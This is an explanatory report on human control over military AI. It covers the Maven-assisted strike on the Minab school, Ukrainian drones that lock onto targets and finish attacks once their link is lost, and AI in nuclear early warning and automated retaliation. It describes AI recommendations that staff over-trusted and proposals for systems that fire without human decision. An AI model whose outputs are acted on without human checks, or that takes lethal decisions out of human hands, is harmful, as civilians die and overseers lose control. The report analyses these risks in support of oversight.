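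The building had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite pictures show a wall between the school and the base by about 2016, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. The school also had a website. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the database the military uses to develop targets. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries, and its replacement is years late. The Decoder reports that people reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry.

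The error was therefore already old when the planning began. Most of what is known about the next steps comes from a Bloomberg investigation, carried in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which quotes unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. They said that staff fed the site into Maven with other possible targets, still labelled as an IRGC facility, and that it emerged among the targets recommended for the first day. Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Some Centcom staff expected it to warn them about stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain why.

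Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company may be right about its contract, but staff had relied on a check that nobody was making. After the strike, Palantir added a function that searches the intelligence again for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies.

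At least two human checks might have found the school. Specialists in preventing civilian harm had routinely reviewed targets in recent years, though no rule required it. Hegseth's cuts reduced Centcom's team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed Minab. The officials attributed this to the cuts and to a decision to leave the team out of planning. Bloomberg found it unclear whether a review would have raised doubts. The other check, target vetting, is also optional and tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. It is unclear whether anyone vetted this target. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting before the first day of a campaign.

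The time pressure in Minab was very different from that on the crew of the *Vincennes*, because the school was not moving or threatening anyone and staff put it on a list before the attack began. Spending twenty minutes checking each of 1,000 targets would take about 333 hours, or 42 eight-hour shifts, which a large headquarters could manage in a few days. The officials said the order for an overwhelming first blow left less time to finalise targets. But a government that chooses when to attack can usually also choose to attack fewer buildings on the first day.

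### What is established about AI's part

The Pentagon has not published a finding that AI contributed to the strike. Many outlets have repeated the claim that it did, including Hindustan Times in *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* and The New Indian Express in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, but both articles rely on officials cited by Bloomberg, so their agreement adds little evidence. The officials had direct knowledge of the inquiry, so their account is worth taking seriously, but readers cannot check it.

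If the account is right, Maven's recommendations included the site, and people trusted the software too much. The false label was already in the database, which suggests that an AI model did not mistake the school for a naval base. It is not public whether Claude, rather than some simpler part of Maven, ranked the site or drafted a justification for attacking it. The New Indian Express notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has said that people keep the final authority over what to strike and when.

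Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported in March that former officials blamed old data that people had maintained. The later claim of overreliance could also be true, since one person can supply a wrong label and another can trust the software to have checked it. Armed forces have also made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people after planners had located the wrong building and databases still listed the embassy at its old address. Maven may have increased the number of old entries that staff can turn into targets in one day.

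Nobody has published how long any officer spent approving the Minab strike. The "minutes" in the Bloomberg account refer to preparing target lists, so they are not an American equivalent of the 20 seconds spent approving targets in Gaza.

In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. EconoTimes describes the suspected crime as attacking a civilian object, while Hindustan Times describes this strike and another American one as indiscriminate attacks. The mission said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence", which is a more serious conclusion than the chain of smaller mistakes described by officials cited by Bloomberg. A court could not decide between the two accounts without knowing what information the planners had.

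The Pentagon's inquiry into the school strike in Iran began in March. According to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent, a general from outside Centcom submitted a first version in April, and Centcom has held it since. In mid-October officials planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 22 November the Russian site 72News reported that the causes had still not been given, and the report does not seem to have been released by early December. The House committee's draft of the defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the report within 30 days of completing it, but the Pentagon could put off that deadline by continuing to describe a nearly finished inquiry as incomplete.

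### Ukraine's self-guiding drones

In Ukraine, software usually takes over after a person has chosen the target. Russian jamming often cuts the radio link as a drone descends, and a pilot who loses the picture usually misses. With "target lock", the pilot marks a target on the screen, and software compares each new camera image with the last and corrects the drone's course. If the link fails, the drone keeps flying toward the marked target. Dnes.bg, a Bulgarian site relaying Business Insider, describes a module called TFL-1 that adds this ability to ordinary drones.

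VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes a strike in which the crew chose the target and the drone finished the attack on its own. A reconnaissance drone had seen signs of a Russian drone crew in abandoned warehouses near Borysivka, and two attacks with ordinary drones had failed because of jamming. A pilot, Lipa, then flew a semi-autonomous drone, the Bumblebee, above the site while his navigator, Bober, compared the camera image with a digital map and confirmed the building. Lipa locked the target and flipped a switch. The drone lost its link on the way down, kept going, and exploded against the outer wall. It is not known whether it hurt anyone.

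Lipa and Bober made the last human decision when they locked the target. They could not have called off the attack after the link failed. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last kilometre in 36 seconds, long enough for a person to walk about 50 metres. Somebody could therefore enter or leave the warehouse after the last decision. The risk is modest when pilots lock a target from a few hundred metres away, and it grows with distance.

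The accounts do not give a typical time for approval. A short approval time might matter less here than in Gaza, because a pilot can see in 20 seconds that a vehicle in a field is a tank, while establishing from a name on a list that a man belongs to an armed group takes longer.

A pilot's control over the decision to attack is less secure when software proposes the target. A user of such a system told Radio Svoboda that the AI can find a target from a kilometre away and mark it with a small square when the pilot might not even see it. A pilot who locks onto the square without recognising what is inside has approved the attack but relied on the software to identify the object. The weapon could still count as semi-autonomous under the American definitions, because an operator selected the target.

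### Do the drones choose their own targets?

Some of the technology for this exists. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian expert describes drones that an operator guides to an area, where they search for and identify a target themselves. He also warns that a navigation error on a 200-kilometre flight could cause such a drone to target friendly forces or civilians. He is describing what drones can do, and showing that one did this in combat would require more evidence.

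Evidence of drones attacking on their own is scarce. In 2023 the maker of the Saker Scout drone told New Scientist that the drone had done so on a small scale, but the company has an interest in making that claim. Ukraine said that the warheads of some drones in Operation Spiderweb armed themselves when they detected targets. It also said that the operation hit 41 aircraft, while American officials put the number at about 20, so official accounts of the raid need independent checking.

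According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now studies combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, said the systems now on the battlefield still largely keep a person in control. VTC News reports that drones under full human control still cause most of the casualties. One reason is that the software is limited. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

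There seems to be no public case of a Ukrainian drone killing civilians because its terminal guidance failed. That may be because the guidance works well, or because there is a lack of investigators at the front. Human control doesn't protect civilians if the operator wants to hit them. UN investigators concluded in 2025 that Russian operators had deliberately hunted civilians around Kherson with short-range drones, watching them on live video.

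### What approval stopped and what it let through

The table compares what is public about approval in the three wars.

| | Who approved | Time for a check | What approval let through | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza | Intelligence officers and the commanders who ordered strikes | About 20 seconds, by one officer's account | Men wrongly marked as militants, by the officers' account | Presumably some women marked by mistake |
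| Iran | Centcom commanders | Not public | A school labelled as a military facility | Not public |
| Ukraine | The drone's crew | Not public | No documented case | Not public |

Public evidence overstates how often human reviewers fail, so the nearly empty last column does not prove that approval is useless. Rejecting a bad target may leave no trace but a deleted file, whereas approving one can leave a destroyed building and grieving families. The Israeli military has released videos of crews calling off strikes after seeing civilians, which show that a person can stop an attack late. But the military chose which videos to release, and they do not show whether software had proposed the targets.

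A count of rejections would help show how well reviewers catch bad targets, but it would not be enough. Suppose reviewers see 1,000 nominations and reject 40, all correctly. They caught every bad target if there were only 40, but just a tenth of them if there were 400. To estimate how many they missed, an independent team could recheck a random 100 of the 960 approved targets, using sources that the first reviewers did not use. If the team finds six bad targets, about 58 of the 960 are probably bad, which means the reviewers caught about 40 out of 98, or 41%. A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate, but no government has published even a rough one.

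For Gaza, the most useful records would be the sample used to test Lavender, the definition of a militant that staff applied, and the civilian harm that officers expected before each strike. Comparing these with the actual deaths would help distinguish deaths caused by bad identification from deaths allowed by a permissive limit on civilian harm. For Minab, investigators would need the site's entry in Maven, its ranking with and without the AI, the date of the newest picture anyone opened, and the name of the person who decided whether vetting was necessary. The Pentagon presumably has most of these already.

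Ukraine's records are harder to keep because the explosion usually destroys the drone's memory. The drone can transmit an image when it locks onto a target, but not what its camera records after the link fails. At Borysivka, a second drone filmed the impact. Without a second drone, a crew may never learn whether the first one hit the target they chose.

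## How is human control kept over nuclear weapons?

Governments disagree about how much control people should have over drones, but most agree that people should control nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists statements in favour of human control from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea. Most of these statements concern the final decision to use the weapons. They cover the earlier steps in less detail, although those steps determine what the leader knows when making that decision and are likely to be where AI is used first.

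### From warning to launch

The American procedure is the best documented, mainly because former officials have described it, although the plans themselves are secret. It has six steps:

1. Detection: satellites pick up the heat of rocket engines within about a minute. Ground radars see the missiles some minutes later, once they have risen above the horizon.
2. Assessment: officers at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks, judge whether the sensors are working and how likely it is that the attack is real.
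3. Advice: the president joins a conference call with senior officials and commanders, who describe the attack and the prepared options for responding.
4. Decision: only the president can order a nuclear strike, and nobody else has to agree.
5. Authentication: an officer in the Pentagon's command centre reads out a challenge, and the president answers with a code from a card. The code proves who is giving the order, but not that the order is sensible.
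6. Launch: the command centre sends a coded message. Crews compare it with codes in their own safes, and at least two people must act together to fire.

A missile from a Russian silo takes about half an hour to reach the United States, while one from a submarine near the coast might take fifteen minutes or less. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide how to respond. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA and then the Pentagon, estimated three to seven minutes. Both estimates are about the Cold War, and neither is an official limit.

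An example with invented figures shows why the president has so little time to decide. Suppose detecting and assessing an attack takes eight minutes, reaching and briefing the president takes four, and sending the order and launching the land-based missiles takes twelve. If the enemy missile arrives in thirty minutes, the president has six minutes to decide. If it arrives in fifteen, there is no time to decide, because the other steps take twenty-four.

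The six-minute deadline applies only if the president wants to fire the land-based missiles before enemy warheads destroy them. American submarines at sea would probably survive an attack and could retaliate hours later, so the president can wait to see whether any warheads explode. The deadline therefore results partly from the policy of keeping the option to launch on a warning.

AI could be used in most of these steps without being involved in the launch order. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* predicts that it will be used first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes two American projects. In 2024 the arms maker Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that estimates whether an object is likely to be a missile from its speed,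 shape and altitude. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to combine data from satellites, radars and other sources, and to find connections that analysts might miss. Later, software could also draft the president's options or predict how the enemy would respond to each.

### What governments have promised

The main commitments differ in what they cover and in their legal force.

| Date | Who | Key words | Force |
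|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | National policy |
| August 2022 | United States, Britain and France | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Political commitment |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political understanding |
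| December 2024 | US Congress | AI should not compromise "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Statute, as a statement of policy |
| May 2026 | United States | "in all cases" a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions | National policy |
| 2026 | Russia | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" (unofficial translation) | National policy |

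Congress wrote only one of these into law, and that one is weaker than its status as a statute suggests. The provision, reproduced online in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, says what AI "should not compromise" but contains no ban, penalty or duty to report. It protects human action in carrying out the president's decision but does not mention the advice behind that decision.

The joint pledge of August 2022 goes further because it covers "informing" the decision. A program that assembles warning data is surely critical to informing the president, so a person would have to be involved. But "involvement" could mean that an experienced officer checks the radar data herself, or that she only relays the program's conclusion by telephone. According to the Arms Control Association, states have no agreed definitions or guidelines for using AI in nuclear operations.

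The wording of the American commitment may have become looser. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear policy promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration's 2026 version adds "in all cases" but leaves out the words about critical actions. Read literally, the new version would require only one person somewhere in the process of informing the president. The change may just be loose drafting, since the Arms Control Association treats the new sentence as reaffirming the old policy.

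In its statement, Russia promises oversight by the country's highest military and political leaders but does not specify which steps people must carry out. In a November 2025 white paper, China went a little beyond the 2024 understanding by saying that people must take "the ultimate responsibility" and keep "all relevant weapons systems" under their control, but it did not give details either.

### Votes and talks since 2025

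On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. The resolution "demands" human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to tell other states how they implement them. The resolution is not legally binding.

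The vote on the resolution was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, France and Britain voted against it. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour, as RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes, although most had already promised human control. The resolution goes further than those promises because it covers the whole command system and invites questions about how each state runs it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* also quotes a US complaint that a companion resolution risked "creating a global governance regime".

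Governments have added little since. The first draft of the Political Declaration included the three allies' nuclear pledge, but the final text left it out, and no wider group of states has adopted a binding version. The May 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the obvious place to adopt one, ended without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). India told a UN committee in October that the decision to use nuclear weapons "should be taken by humans", News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports.

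The leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. On the same day, Xi called for keeping AI under human control and Trump opposed global rules for it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The dialogue could still cover AI in nuclear command, but none of the three has committed to that.

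The most significant change would be a provision in the Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill, if it survives the negotiations. The Arms Control Association reports that the provision would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", whereas the 2024 provision was not a ban. It would not stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed to forbid in a separate bill. Bill text from Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) also counts any use of AI relating to nuclear command, control and communications as a "high-consequence" application. Such uses are a very clear example of what the same phrase in the Political Declaration should cover.

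### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other American headquarters showed a large Soviet missile attack because data simulating one had got into the live warning system. Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found that neither had detected a launch, and dismissed the warning after about six minutes.

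On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip in a device that sent messages from NORAD to other headquarters put 2s where there should have been zeros. Displays showed a changing number of missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. NORAD's own sensors had detected no missiles. The same fault set off another alarm three days later.

Gates writes in his memoirs that a warning of this kind nearly reached President Jimmy Carter. An aide telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report about 250 incoming missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, the aide called again to say that other warning systems had not detected any launches. Gates links the story to the simulated attack of 1979, but that alarm came in the daytime, so the hour fits June 1980 better.

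In both years, people prevented a worse outcome by checking the displays against the satellites and radars. However careful they were, they could do this only because those sensors worked separately from the part that had failed.

The response to the Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 depended more on one man. Satellites reported an American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to report to his superiors before ground radars could have detected any missiles. He told them it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and partly because he distrusted the new satellite system. The radars later detected nothing, which confirmed his judgement. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket engines.

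The warning did not fit Petrov's idea of how a nuclear war would start. Software that only looked for heat could not have made that comparison. But he later admitted that he had been far from certain, and another officer might have reported an attack. A report would not necessarily have led to war, since the officer on duty could not launch anything and his superiors could have waited for radar confirmation.

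These three cases are a biased sample because people discuss them as examples of good human judgement. In 1988, the crew of the *Vincennes* had correct readings in front of them and still believed they were under attack. A safer conclusion is that people are most useful when they have independent evidence and enough time to examine it.

### How AI could mislead a president who still decides

American practice is to look for confirmation from two kinds of sensor that work in different ways, usually infrared satellites and radars. With invented numbers, suppose that each produces a convincing false alarm once a year and that each alarm lasts ten minutes. If the faults are unrelated, the two alarms overlap only when one starts within ten minutes of the other, before or after. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the expected number of overlaps a year is:

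1 × 1 × 20 / 525,600 ≈ 0.00004

That is about once in 26,000 years. If the Pentagon fed data from both sensors into one AI program that produced a single picture, the program itself might generate a false report of an attack, say once in fifty years. If officers saw only that picture, the president would receive a false warning about once in fifty years, and the satellites and radars would both appear to have detected an attack. The failures in 1979 and 1980 also occurred in shared equipment, but officers could bypass it and check the sensors directly.

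A president who acted on such a warning would have kept "human control over the decision", as Biden and Xi promised, but that would not have helped. Automation bias makes this worse, but even a sceptical president could not test the program's conclusion in six minutes.

The options can mislead in the same way. If software ranks three responses by how many American lives each is expected to save, the president may never ask about a fourth, such as waiting for the radars. The estimates would also rest on guesses about how an enemy leader would behave in a nuclear war, and there is hardly any evidence about that.

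The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. One useful rule would require data from at least one type of warning sensor to reach officers by a separate path that doesn't involve AI. Another would require every briefing to include the option of waiting and to identify any conclusion that comes from software. States could adopt such rules without revealing their war plans, but they would find it hard to check whether a rival was following them.

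### The case for more automation

AI might have prevented some of the false alarms. Agahi suggests that software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and look for odd sensor readings that point to a malfunction. Comparing signatures might have identified the reflected sunlight in 1983, and checking for odd readings might have caught the impossible changes in the number of missiles in 1980.

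Faster analysis could also give the leader more time. In the hypothetical time budget above, cutting three minutes from the assessment would give the president nine minutes instead of six. The UN resolution raises the opposite worry, that AI will shorten the time for a response. The outcome depends on whether governments give the saved minutes to the leader or use them to launch sooner.

The main technical objection is that nobody has data from a real nuclear attack. Engineers can train software on test launches and simulations, but a real attack might look different, particularly if the enemy tried to deceive the sensors. Agahi also points out that recognising a launch is easier than judging whether it is a threat, which requires understanding the political and military situation. AI therefore seems most useful for finding faulty sensors, as long as officers can still see the original readings.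 A false report of a fault would then take some of their attention but would not hide an attack.

Automating retaliation is a much more radical proposal. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes the Soviet precedent, a system called Perimeter or Dead Hand. If it detected a nuclear attack on Soviet territory and could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs a similar system. An enemy may hope to escape retaliation by killing the president and cutting communications within minutes, and a system that retaliates anyway would remove that hope. It might also make a leader less hasty, because the country could still respond if he waited and the attack turned out to be real.

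American submarines already provide much of this assurance, since an enemy would have to find and destroy them almost simultaneously. Perimeter is also a poor precedent for removing people, because an official still made the last decision. A fully automatic system would have fired in response to a convincing false alarm, without allowing the six minutes that officers used to assess the alarm in 1979. Also requiring proof of nuclear explosions would make such a system safer, but it could still fire if an accidental or terrorist nuclear explosion coincided with a communications failure.

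A government might also want automation for a less defensive reason, to make its nuclear threats more convincing. Threats against a nuclear-armed opponent are usually hard to believe, because carrying them out would invite retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes them more credible in an experiment with British members of parliament and the general public. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia and threatens to attack NATO countries, including Britain, with nuclear weapons if they help Estonia. Participants found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated the threatened attack.

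A survey cannot show what a government would do in a real crisis, but the result is worrying because it gives an aggressor a reason to hand the decision to a computer. The threat is more convincing because Russia's leaders appear unable to stop the attack, but they would also be unable to stop it if the computer mistook a NATO exercise for troops on their way to Estonia.
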